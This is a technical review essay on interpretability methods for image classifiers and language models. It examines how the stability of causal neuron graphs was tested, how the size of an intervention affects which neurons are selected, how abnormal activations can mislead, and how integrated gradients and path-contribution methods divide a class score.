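Ahmad and colleagues posted their preprint in May 2023 and revised it in June. It describes the same 1,000 runs and gives the same result of 98% to 100%, but they stated their conclusions more confidently in the published version.

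In the preprint, Ahmad and colleagues take the stability of the graphs as a sign that the activated signals are important, and write that single neurons "might indeed be representative" of the model's behaviour. In the published version, they call the signals in the graphs "trustworthy" and write that their interventions discover the neurons "truly representative of model's behavior". The published account of the test contains no new evidence that would justify the stronger wording.

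Even the cautious wording is stronger than the test supports. A representative neuron has to account for something the network does, such as telling wolves from malamutes, but the 1,000 runs only compare the algorithm's selections with each other.

### Noise on the picture

The noise test uses the local Lipschitz estimate, a measure of how far an explanation moves when its input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed it because they wanted similar inputs to have similar explanations. For a picture x with an explanation map s(x), the estimate is

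$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x} \frac{\lVert s(x) - s(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert},$$

where the double bars stand for the ordinary (Euclidean) distance. If changing the picture by a distance of 2 moves the map by a distance of 6, the ratio is 3. A lower estimate means a more stable explanation.

Explanations can be unstable by this measure. In one example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that a person could hardly see the change. The classifier's probability for the correct class went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map, which marks the pixels the class score is most sensitive to, looked completely different.

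Ahmad and colleagues changed the pictures with white noise and took the largest ratio from 10 runs per picture. They compared their maps with those of seven other methods for LeNet on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. For the four larger networks, they used ten ImageNet classes and eight other methods. Their maps had the lowest estimates in every comparison. They show the results as bars on logarithmic scales, without a table of values, so readers can only roughly judge the size of the differences.

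The graph stays the same for the clean and the noisy version of each picture. The map at a neuron i averages the signals from its J critical neighbours in the layer before:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{ji} * a_j(x),$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activation map of neuron j, $w_{ji}$ the filter on its connection to i, and ∗ stands for convolution. The difference between the maps for a clean picture x and a noisy one x′ is then

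$$s_i(x) - s_i(x') = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{ji} * \big(a_j(x) - a_j(x')\big).$$

Both sides of the comparison use the same neurons and filters, and only the activations differ. The estimate therefore measures how strongly a fixed set of neurons reacts to noise. A random set of channels from the same layer might do just as well, but Ahmad and colleagues don't report trying one.

Testing the graph itself would mean adding noise to the 100 pictures, running the whole algorithm on them, and seeing which neurons change. Ten repeats would take less than six hours for one class in ResNet18.

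*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that the estimate describes the explanation function, not the classifier. So a low value isn't evidence that the classifier is robust to noise.

### Is the comparison with other methods fair?

Some of the advantage may come from the resolution of the maps. Ahmad and colleagues take their maps from the last convolutional layer, which in ResNet18 divides a standard ImageNet picture into a 7 by 7 grid. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel largely averages out over such big cells, whereas a saliency map has a separate value for every pixel. The baselines do not include Grad-CAM, a popular method that would have been a good comparison because it also usually takes its maps from the last convolutional layer.

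The Lipschitz estimate also depends on the scale of the maps. Dividing every value in a map by 100 divides the estimate by 100, although the map is no more stable. In one illustration, Ahmad and colleagues normalise their maps to look like probabilities for each pixel. If they had done the same in the noise test, the values of an ImageNet map would average about 0.00002, far less than in a map whose peak is set to 1. They don't specify the scaling for this test. Unless they used a common scale for all methods, scaling could account for differences of several orders of magnitude.

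Ten random draws are also a weak search for the worst case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an optimiser to search for the most damaging change, with up to 200 evaluations per input for most methods. Random noise seldom produces such a change. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so it can change in 784 independent directions, and a random step typically puts only about 1/28 of its length into any one of them. If a map is sensitive in just one direction, 10 random steps will probably miss most of the effect. The noise was the same for every method, so this doesn't make the ranking unfair, but the values probably understate each method's worst case.

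Researchers limit these tests because of the computing time. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calculates that if an explanation method needs 200 steps per map, testing it on 100 pictures with 50 perturbations each takes a million evaluations.

Ahmad and colleagues used noise that was not especially small, with a mean and spread of 0.1. If the spread is a standard deviation, about half of the pixels change by more than 0.1, the largest change that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed to any input value. This noise may change the classifier's prediction on some pictures, and then the explanation ought to change too. For example, if the prediction changes from "white wolf" to "malamute", a map that stays the same is a bad explanation of at least one of the two predictions.

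*There is More to Attention* (2025), which evaluates explanations of vision transformers (a newer type of image classifier), deals with this problem by using a measure called Local Surrogate Stability alongside the Lipschitz one. It penalises a change in the explanation only if the model's behaviour stays the same. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how often the noise changed a prediction.

A stable map may still be wrong, so *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* recommends measuring faithfulness, or whether the explanation matches what the model uses, alongside noise and stability. Ahmad and colleagues measured faithfulness by covering the picture regions that each map ranked highest and recording how the class probability fell. On ImageNet, their maps were much more stable than those of the other methods but only about as faithful.

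### Has anyone repeated the tests?

No replication of either test from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist. The published paper doesn't link to any code, so anyone trying to replicate the tests would have to guess details such as how the maps were scaled.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, come closest to repeating the 1,000 runs. They ran their own procedure for selecting neurons 40 times on each of 100 ImageNet classes, and two selections for the same class shared 97.3% of their neurons on average. Unlike Ahmad and colleagues, they varied the pictures. Each run drew 1,000 random subsets of a class's pictures and selected the neurons that came up consistently.

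But this number, too, is high partly by design. A neuron's selection rate over 1,000 random subsets has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so two runs on the same pool of pictures will nearly always agree except on borderline cases. Anani and colleagues also leave out any neuron whose selection is uncertain. They don't use path interventions to score neurons, so their result can't confirm or refute Ahmad and colleagues' result.

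*SALVE* (2025) is more relevant to the other half of the question, the strength of the intervention. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that splits a layer's activations into separate features, and gradually increased the suppression of the main feature for a class such as "Church". Accuracy on churches barely changed until the suppression passed a certain strength, then dropped sharply. The features varied across 10 autoencoders with different random starting weights, but the curve of accuracy against suppression strength kept the same shape.

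Accuracy changes only when another class overtakes "Church", and the "Church" logit may have been falling steadily long before that. A threshold like this therefore doesn't establish that weak interventions miss important neurons. Ahmad and colleagues measure logits, so their method could detect an effect at strengths where the accuracy curve is still flat. No one has tested whether it would select the same neurons at those strengths.

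## When does intervention size change which neurons are picked?

In the last layer of a classifier, halving a neuron's signal selects the same neurons as removing it, whatever the network has learned. In earlier layers, the two interventions can select different neurons, because an intervention's effect may not be proportional to the share of the signal it removes.

### Where size can't matter

In the last hidden layer, cutting neuron j's connection removes the product $w_j\,a_j(x)$ from the logit. Multiplying the weight by β instead gives a treatment effect of

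$$TE_j(x) = \beta w_j a_j(x) - w_j a_j(x) = -(1-\beta)\, w_j\, a_j(x).$$

Halving the signal has exactly half the effect of removing it, on every picture. The average effect over n pictures is $-(1-\beta)\,w_j\,\bar{a}_j$ and the standard deviation is $(1-\beta)\,|w_j|\,s_{a_j}$, where $\bar{a}_j$ and $s_{a_j}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation. For any β below 1, the factor 1 − β cancels out of the test statistic:

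$$t_j = \frac{-(1-\beta)\, w_j\, \bar{a}_j}{(1-\beta)\,|w_j|\, s_{a_j}/\sqrt{n}} = -\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,\frac{\bar{a}_j}{s_{a_j}/\sqrt{n}}.$$

The preprint's z-score has the same form, so it doesn't change either. Pooling the spread over the whole layer makes no difference, because every effect in the layer shrinks by the same factor, and so does the pooled spread. Even the ranking of the neurons by average effect stays the same. The 1,000 runs with varying β were therefore almost bound to agree perfectly in this layer.

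Intervention size would matter here only for a rule with a fixed threshold. Suppose a method selected a neuron only if intervening on it lowered the logit by at least 0.5. A neuron contributing 0.8 would qualify if it were removed, but not if it were halved, since that would lower the logit by only 0.4.

### Deeper layers of a ReLU network

Further down, a neuron's signal has to pass through other neurons before it reaches the logit. For a given picture, each ReLU is either on or off, and max-pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping only the largest value in each small patch, picks one value and drops the others. As long as the intervention doesn't change any of these choices, the rest of the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by fixed weights. (Batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks use, fits this description too, since a trained network applies it with fixed constants.)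 The treatment effect is then

$$TE_j(x) = -(1-\beta)\, g_j(x),$$

where $g_j(x)$ is the total that neuron j contributes to the logit through the connections being scaled. To calculate it, one multiplies the activation by the weights along each open route and adds up the routes. The contribution varies between pictures but doesn't depend on β, so 1 − β cancels as before.

The condition is strict because no ReLU or max-pooling choice may change for any of the pictures. ResNet18 computes more than a million ReLU outputs for a single ImageNet picture, so removing a neuron in an early layer will almost certainly switch some ReLUs on or off. A ReLU's output is zero at the point where it switches, so the logit doesn't jump there but starts to change at a different rate. A plot of the logit against β is therefore made of connected straight segments. The plot may stay nearly straight despite many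 small bends, but one bend at an important neuron can change the conclusion.

### Why ConvNeXt is different

ConvNeXt replaces ReLU with GELU, which multiplies a sum z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The resulting curve is close to ReLU for large sums but has no straight segments. If one neuron supplies an entire sum of 1, halving its signal lowers the GELU output from 0.84 to 0.35, which is 59% of the effect of removing the signal. With a sum of 4, halving the signal has 51% of the effect of removing it.

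ConvNeXt also uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a set of channels from each channel and divides by their standard deviation. It computes both from the current picture, so weakening one channel changes the normalised values of all the others. Here is an example with three channels whose activations are 4, 2 and 0:

| Intervention on channel 1 | Activations | Normalised values |
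|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Halved | 2, 2, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
| Removed | 0, 2, 0 | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 |

Channel 3's normalised value falls by 0.19 when channel 1 is halved and rises by 0.52 when channel 1 is removed, even though the intervention never changes channel 3 directly. If the logit depended only on channel 3, channel 1 would be critical at one intervention size and distracting at the other.

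Using only three channels exaggerates the problem. ConvNeXt-Tiny normalises over at least 96 channels, so a single channel usually has little influence on the mean or the spread. No normalisation follows its final linear layer, so size can't matter there. A slight departure from proportionality will also rarely push a neuron's test statistic across the threshold for changing category. Ahmad and colleagues report agreement of 98% to 100%, including for ConvNeXt, so a stable selection doesn't require exact proportionality, at least for β up to 0.5.

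### Two neurons that change places

A single ReLU is enough to reverse a ranking. Take a logit that depends on two neurons, a and b:

$$\text{logit} = 2a + \mathrm{ReLU}(3b - 2), \qquad a = b = 1.$$

The intact logit is 2 + 1 = 3. Weakening a lowers it by 2(1 − β), in proportion to the signal removed. Weakening b lowers it by 3(1 − β) until a third of b's signal is gone. At that point the ReLU's output has fallen from 1 to 0, and weakening b further has no effect. The drop from weakening b is therefore min(3(1 − β), 1).

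| Kept fraction β | Signal removed | Cost of weakening a | Cost of weakening b | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 | b |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 | b |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.5 | 1 | a |
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 1 | a |

The top-ranked neuron changes from a to b as β rises above 0.5. If a test used only values up to 0.5, a would rank first in every run, or tie with b at 0.5, so adding runs would not reveal the change.

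The selection rule determines whether the reversal changes the causal graph. A method that keeps only the strongest neuron picks neuron b for a 10% intervention and neuron a for removal. Any method that keeps a fixed number of neurons can also change its picks at the cut-off. A significance test is less sensitive to the reversal, and would keep both neurons at every intervention size if all pictures of the class behaved like this one.

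The significance test can still change its verdict when pictures differ. Imagine a neuron c and 100 pictures of wolves. On 50 of them, c supports the wolf logit through a ReLU like the one after b, so weakening it costs min(3(1 − β), 1). On the other 50, weakening it raises the logit by 1.8(1 − β). With each neuron's own spread in the test, the results are:

| β | Average effect | t | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
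| 0.9 | −0.06 | −2.5 | critical |
| 0.75 | −0.15 | −2.5 | critical |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.5 | neutral |
| 0.25 | +0.18 | 1.5 | neutral |
| 0 | +0.40 | 2.8 | distracting |

The loss on the first 50 pictures stops growing early, while the gain on the other 50 keeps growing until the signal is gone. So c is critical, neutral or distracting depending on the size of the intervention.

The 1,000 runs might have shown part of this. Between β = 0 and β = 0.5, c goes from distracting to neutral, which lowers its appearance frequency if Ahmad and colleagues counted distracting neurons. If they counted only critical ones, c appears in no run and is missing from the percentages, as is every neuron that is critical only under weak interventions.

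### Sensitivity and dependence

Neither ranking of a and b is wrong. A weak intervention measures local sensitivity, or how fast the logit changes when the signal changes slightly. If one scales all of a neuron's outgoing connections and divides the effect by the share of the signal removed, then for smaller and smaller interventions the result approaches

$$\lim_{\beta \to 1} \frac{TE_j(x)}{1-\beta} = -\,a_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}_k}{\partial a_j}(x),$$

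which is the activation times the gradient of the logit, with a minus sign. (For a convolutional channel, one adds this up over all positions in the map.) In the example, this gives −2 for a and −3 for b. A researcher who only wants local sensitivity doesn't need to run separate interventions, because the standard backpropagation procedure computes the gradients for all neurons in one pass.

Removal measures how much the logit depends on having the signal at all. The logit drops by 2 without a but only by 1 without b, because it stops falling once b has lost a third of its signal.

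Strong interventions can also find neurons that weak ones miss. Suppose two neurons, c and d, together contribute min(c + d, 1) to a class's score, and each has an activation of 0.7. (A network can compute this function with a single ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − c − d).) Their sum is 1.4, so the contribution is capped at 1 and its gradient is zero. Halving c lowers the sum to 1.05, which leaves the contribution unchanged, but removing c lowers the sum to 0.7 and reduces the contribution by 0.3. If both activations were 1, the neurons would be fully redundant, and even removing c would have no effect.

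The right intervention size depends on what the researcher wants to know. Ahmad and colleagues propose repairing a classifier by blocking distracting filters completely, and β = 0 is the natural choice there because it tests the change they intend to make. A weak intervention is usually more informative for finding out why one wolf picture gets a slightly higher score than another, because the activations of most neurons will differ between two similar pictures without falling to zero.

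### Changing the picture by degrees

The pattern of effects across many intervention sizes can be more informative than any single comparison. Penzel and Denzler apply this idea to image properties, such as the colour of an animal's fur, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. They intervene on the classifier's input rather than its neurons, so their method can show that fur colour affects the prediction but not which neurons respond to it.

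They use a thought experiment about an age classifier to show how comparing only two states can mislead. As a young person's hair turns from brown to grey, the classifier may predict an older age. As it turns from grey to white, the prediction may become young again, because some young people have platinum blonde hair. Comparing only brown with white would suggest that hair colour has no effect.

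To capture such cases, Penzel and Denzler use an image-editing model to change one property in small steps and record the classifier's output at each step. Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of the slope along the way:

$$E\big[\,|\nabla_X F|\,\big] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\nabla_x F(I_{x_i})\big|,$$

where $I_{x_i}$ is the image at step i of m and F is the classifier's output. Since the slopes enter without their signs, a rise followed by an equal fall gives a high score instead of zero. Random fluctuations raise the score too, so they compare it with the scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the steps.

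One experiment used three networks trained to tell cats from dogs. The first was trained on ordinary data, the second on only dark cats and light dogs, and the third on only light cats and dark dogs. When the fur in a picture of a light-furred dog was gradually darkened, both biased networks changed their prediction along the way, while the unbiased one kept predicting "dog". Yet their scores for how strongly they responded to fur color were close, at about 0.011 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, so a network can respond strongly to a property without changing its prediction. The scores differed more when averaged over all the dark-furred test cats, whose fur the editing model lightened. They were 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

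The score works even better for a known problem with skin-lesion classifiers. Some training sets show colourful patches only next to harmless moles, and a network may learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Penzel and Denzler faded such patches into pictures of melanomas, from invisible to fully opaque. The score was 0.0053 for a ResNet18 trained on the biased data, compared with 0.0006 for one trained without patches. As the patch became more visible, the biased network's average prediction changed from melanoma to harmless.

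They also found a real case that resembles the hair-colour example. They photographed toy animals on a turntable and measured how well CLIP, a model that matches images with text, matched each picture to the animal's name. The match was best when the animal stood sideways to the camera and worst when it faced the camera or faced away from it, so the quality of the match rose and fell twice in a full turn. Comparing only the front and back views would have made orientation look almost irrelevant.

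One could trace a neuron's effect in the same way, by lowering β from 1 to 0 in small steps. For neuron c in the example above, this would show that the effect changes sign, which removal alone does not show.

### Amplifying filters in a small network

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of an intervention on real convolutional filters, but amplified the signal instead of weakening it. Their network classifies CIFAR-10 pictures and has 224 filters in three layers. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different classes, they took a picture of the first class, selected filters that respond mainly to the second (the target), and multiplied those filters' activations by a factor. They counted the intervention as a success if the prediction changed to the target and the target's probability rose by more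 than 0.1.

With 8 filters and factors of 30, 50 and 70, 76.3% of the trials succeeded, compared with an average of 6.7% for random filters, so the selected filters are clearly related to their classes. On pictures that the intact network classified correctly, zeroing a class's 8 filters lowered the accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, while zeroing 8 random filters lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

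The success rate depended heavily on the factor:

| Amplification factor | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44% |
| 30 | 73.3% |
| 50 | 75.6% |
| 70 | 80.0% |
| 90 and 100 | about 80% |

Over all six factors, the success rate was 72%. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because Chouman and colleagues also write that 25 of the 90 pairs failed at every factor, but a success rate of 80% leaves at most 18 failures. This discrepancy is much smaller than the rise from 44% to 80%.

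This rise doesn't show that the choice of filters depends on the intervention size, because Chouman and colleagues selected the filters in advance, by how selectively they respond to a class, and kept them fixed. It also doesn't show that the effect on the logits is out of proportion to the factor, for the same reason as with the accuracy curve in *SALVE*. If the target class's logit starts 12 below the leading one and each additional multiple of the signal closes the gap by 1, a factor of 10 closes it by 9 and leaves the target behind, while a factor of 30 puts the target ahead.

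The experiment shows how one unlucky choice of intervention size could lead a researcher to wrongly dismiss a group of filters. For the 25 resistant pairs, Chouman and colleagues tried larger factors, repeated amplification, other pictures and other settings, and eventually succeeded with 23. They compared the selected filters with random ones only at factors of 30, 50 and 70, so we don't know how many random groups would also have succeeded after as many attempts.

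These factors also push activations far above their normal range. Chouman and colleagues describe one first-layer filter whose activation, averaged over the picture, had a mean of 0.128 and ranged from 0 to 0.31. Multiplying the mean by 10 gives 1.28, about four times the maximum, and multiplying it by 30 gives 3.84, about twelve times. Since the lowest factor they tested was 10, the results don't show what happens closer to the normal range.

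### When zero is an unusual value

A weakened signal can be as abnormal as an amplified one, because zero isn't a normal value for every neuron. The clearest demonstration comes from language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

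Yavuz selected 12 neurons based on the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons left it almost unchanged. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions, so by the usual standards this is a strong causal result.

But when Yavuz replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. The activations had a median magnitude of 2.53 and typically deviated by 0.12 from their average on other questions, so setting them to zero would move them by about 21 times their typical deviation. The model depended on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

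An image classifier could contain such neurons too. A neuron in the last hidden layer with an activation of about 2.5 on every picture and a positive weight to the wolf logit would pass the significance test for "wolf" with a very large t, and it would also pass for every other class to which it had a positive weight. It does raise the wolf score, but by about the same amount on every picture, as a bias would, so it doesn't help distinguish wolves from geese.

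Weakening the neuron less doesn't solve this problem, because the intervention size cancels out of t in that layer. It also doesn't always keep the activation in a normal range. For a neuron like those Yavuz found, halving the signal moves the activation by about 1.27, or more than ten typical deviations. To stay within one deviation, β would have to be at least 0.95, so every value in the range from 0 to 0.5 that Ahmad and colleagues tested would produce an abnormal activation.

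Swapping in a value from another picture x′ is a better test of whether the neuron carries information about the class. In the last hidden layer, the effect would be

$$-w_j\,\big(a_j(x) - a_j(x')\big),$$

which is close to zero for a neuron that is always at about 2.5. With wolves as x and pictures of other classes as x′, the average effect is large only if the neuron behaves differently on wolves.

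Zeroing and swapping sometimes agree. In a second study, Yavuz used questions that need two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz again selected a group of neurons by zeroing, in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and swapping in values from unrelated questions did about as much damage as zeroing. Whether the two methods agree has to be measured in each case, but disagreement is more likely when neurons are selected by zeroing, because this favours neurons whose usual values are far from zero.

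Intervention size can also mean the number of neurons changed. In the two-step study, Yavuz also selected 12 neurons per question for a different intervention, which replaced their activations with those from the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"). This changed the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba" in all three models, and had a similar effect on most of the other questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. For many questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

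On average, the subsets also had about 80% of the summed effects of their individual neurons, so those effects overlapped somewhat. Separate subsets were more common when the model's original margin was small, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. A small margin makes the answer easier to change, so more subsets look sufficient. These findings do not transfer directly to image classifiers, but a list of critical neurons found by removal may be neither minimal nor unique in those models either.

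### Do abnormal activations invalidate the results?

Removing a neuron can create unrealistic states, which may put that neuron in the graph. For example, let e be a channel whose activation is between 2 and 4 on every picture, and let a later neuron compute ReLU(1 − e) and feed the wolf logit with a weight of −3. On real pictures, this later neuron is always off. Halving e leaves it off, since e is still at least 1. Removing e sets it to 0, which turns the later neuron on and lowers the wolf logit by 3 on every picture. The significance test would then call e critical because of a path that is never active on real pictures.

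Comparing removal with halving reveals the problem here, but it wouldn't always. If the later neuron computed ReLU(1.9 − e) instead, halving could also turn it on, and only weaker interventions would leave it off.

An abnormal activation can be harmless, since the later layers may not respond to whatever is unusual about it. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell harmless cases from misleading ones, again in language models. They added hidden pathways to four models. Like the neuron that reads e, these pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt and could become active only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to check exactly which interventions had needed them to produce the expected answer.

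Checking whether an altered activation looks normal is not enough to tell whether an intervention is misleading. On one of the two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she", two common measures of how far an intervention pushes activations from their normal values did worse than guessing at identifying the misleading interventions in all four models.

A better approach was to examine neurons later in the network. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while holding those neurons within the ranges they have on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer. If this removed much of the decision, the decision had depended on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when the hidden pathway pushed single neurons outside their ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

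Planted pathways show that interventions can mislead, but not how often they do. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the share was about 30% in one setting. In that setting, Liu and Chen used an optimiser to search for an intervention that gave the desired answer without using the direction that normally carries the relevant information. Such a search is likely to find unusual routes if there are any. Path interventions only scale existing weights by a fixed factor, so they have less opportunity to use such routes. However, most of the interventions that Liu and Chen tested used activations from real inputs or moved activations along directions learned from them. Removing a neuron whose activation is never near zero is a cruder change than either of these.

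Their check would be easy to adapt to image classifiers. One would record the range of every later neuron's activity on ordinary pictures, then repeat each path intervention while keeping those neurons within their ranges. In the example with channel e, this would hold the silent neuron at zero and remove the effect of −3. Ahmad and colleagues report no such check, so it is unknown what share of their critical neurons are in the graph because of abnormal activity.

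## Can a method avoid choosing a single size?

A method can avoid weakening a neuron by a single chosen amount if it starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and changes it into the actual picture in many small steps. At each step, it calculates how much each neuron contributed to the change in the logit, and it then adds up each neuron's contributions across the steps. Together, the contributions of all the neurons in a layer equal the total change in the logit. However, the researcher still has to choose the baseline, and this choice can change which neuron has the largest contribution.

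### Adding up small changes

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the basic technique, integrated gradients, to divide a class score among the pixels of a picture. The share of pixel i is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where x is the picture, x′ the baseline and F the class score. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps usually comes within 5% of the integral.

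Integration also detects saturated signals, which weak interventions miss. Take the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, but between a baseline of 0 and x = 2 it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so integration attributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to x, the whole rise. In general, the attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in F from the baseline x′ to the input x. This property is called completeness.

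Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the idea to hidden neurons. The conductance of a neuron is the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it. Their formula sums over every pixel, which made it slow to compute, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that it simplifies to

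$$\text{Cond}_j(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{d a_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

To compute a neuron's conductance, one moves from a black image to the picture in small steps. At each step, one multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by how strongly the class score responds to that neuron, then adds up the products. A neuron whose activation stays at 2.5 throughout therefore has a conductance of zero, even though setting its activation to zero could have a large effect, as with the neurons that Yavuz found in a language model.

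### The contribution of one path

Conductance is still a net figure. If a neuron raises the logit through some later neurons and lowers it through others, the two effects cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide the logit more finely, among paths. A path here is a chain of connections from one pixel to the logit, with one neuron in each layer. (The path interventions of Ahmad and colleagues scale connections between two neighbouring layers only.)

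Write $A^l$ for the activation of the path's neuron in layer l, where layer 0 is the pixel and layer L the logit. The contribution of the path is

$$C = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^2}{\partial A^1}\,\frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{d A^0}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

Suppose the pixel brightens by 0.01 in one step and the slopes along the path are 2, −3 and 0.5. The path then contributes 0.01 × 2 × (−3) × 0.5 = −0.03 in this step. If a ReLU on the path is off, its slope is zero, so the path contributes nothing until the ReLU switches on.

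By the chain rule, the contributions of all paths sum exactly to the difference between the logit for the picture and the logit for the baseline. Paths can also be summed in groups. Those that start at one pixel add up to its integrated gradient, and those that pass through one neuron add up to its conductance. Summing the paths through a whole channel is the starting point for a method that looks for patterns across groups of channels. Because neurons, connections and paths all divide the same total, a researcher can compare how much cancellation there is at each level.

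This scheme can also include skip connections. In a vision transformer, Liu and colleagues counted the signals that bypass a block as a separate route. With 512 steps, the contributions for the class "pill bottle" summed to within 0.2% of the actual change in the logit.

### Finding the strongest paths

Even a small network has too many paths to list. One with 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 1.6 billion, and each extra layer multiplies the number by 128.

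Liu and colleagues find the strongest paths without examining every path. Their algorithm builds paths from the input towards the output. For each unfinished path, it calculates an upper bound on the size of any completion's contribution, and it always extends the path with the highest bound. Suppose the unfinished paths are P, with a bound of 0.8, and Q, with a bound of 0.5. The algorithm extends P first. If this produces a complete path with a contribution of 0.6, and no other extension of P has a bound above 0.6, that path must be the strongest in the network, since nothing that begins with Q can exceed 0.5.

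The algorithm calculates the bound separately for each integration step. A single bound for all steps would overestimate paths that are strong at only one step, and the search would waste time on them. On a laptop, the algorithm found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes, using up to 80 GB of memory. It is not guaranteed to stay this fast in wider or deeper networks.

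Liu and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of keeping the most important neurons in each layer and connecting them into paths. To catch all the strongest paths this way, they had to search about 10,000 times as many paths as they wanted to find. Any method that picks neurons layer by layer could miss strong paths, because the neurons with the largest net contributions are often not on them.

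### A neuron that only looks idle

The main example comes from a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on handwritten digits. Neuron 13 in the first hidden layer is active on 561 of the 1,012 validation images of the digit 3, but its net contribution to the "3" logit on these images is close to zero.

There are two possible explanations, either that the neuron's signal fades out in the later layers or that it has strong effects that cancel. To find out which, Liu and colleagues calculated the contributions of the 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths from the neuron through the next two layers to the "3" logit. The positive and negative totals were both large and almost equal. They were similar in size to the totals in other cases where the neuron clearly raised the logit for 9 or lowered the logit for 8.

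The neuron's overall net effect would have been the same under both explanations. Ahmad and colleagues would probably have classified neuron 13 as neutral for the digit 3 if they had cut all its connections. But their algorithm cuts only the connections to critical neurons, so for a neuron with large effects in both directions, the result could depend heavily on which later neurons are critical.

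The neuron is also more relevant to the digit 3 than its net effect suggests. It consistently lowers the "3" logit on images of other digits, which may help the network avoid mistaking them for a 3. Tests that use only images of 3 would not reveal this effect.

Liu and colleagues found neuron 13 by searching for a neuron that was often active but whose contribution hardly followed its activation, so it isn't a typical case. They then checked how common cancellation was among all 128 neurons in the layer, for every combination of image class and logit. They divided the sum of the absolute contributions by the size of the net contribution, so a neuron without cancellation scores 1. This ratio was about three times larger when they split a neuron's effect into paths instead of into its 128 outgoing connections. The distribution of the ratio was almost the same in networks trained from three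 random seeds.

Part of this increase follows from arithmetic. If a connection contributes +1 in total, its paths might contribute +3 and −2, but their absolute values can never sum to less than 1. A finer division therefore always shows at least as much cancellation. The finding is the size of the increase, which was measured in small networks for handwritten digits.

### One neuron per layer in a vision transformer

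In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for one influential neuron in each layer instead of tracing every path. Each layer contains a small fully connected network, whose hidden neurons are the candidates. The base-sized models have 12 layers with 3,072 candidates each.

They keep the picture fixed and scale the selected neurons together from zero to their actual activations $w_1, \dots, w_N$. The joint attribution score is

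$$\text{JAS} = \Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\Big) \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha w_1, \dots, \alpha w_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha,$$

where F is the probability of the correct class. The algorithm begins with the first layer and selects the neuron with the highest score. In the second layer, it selects the neuron that gives the highest joint score together with the first, and so on up to the last layer.

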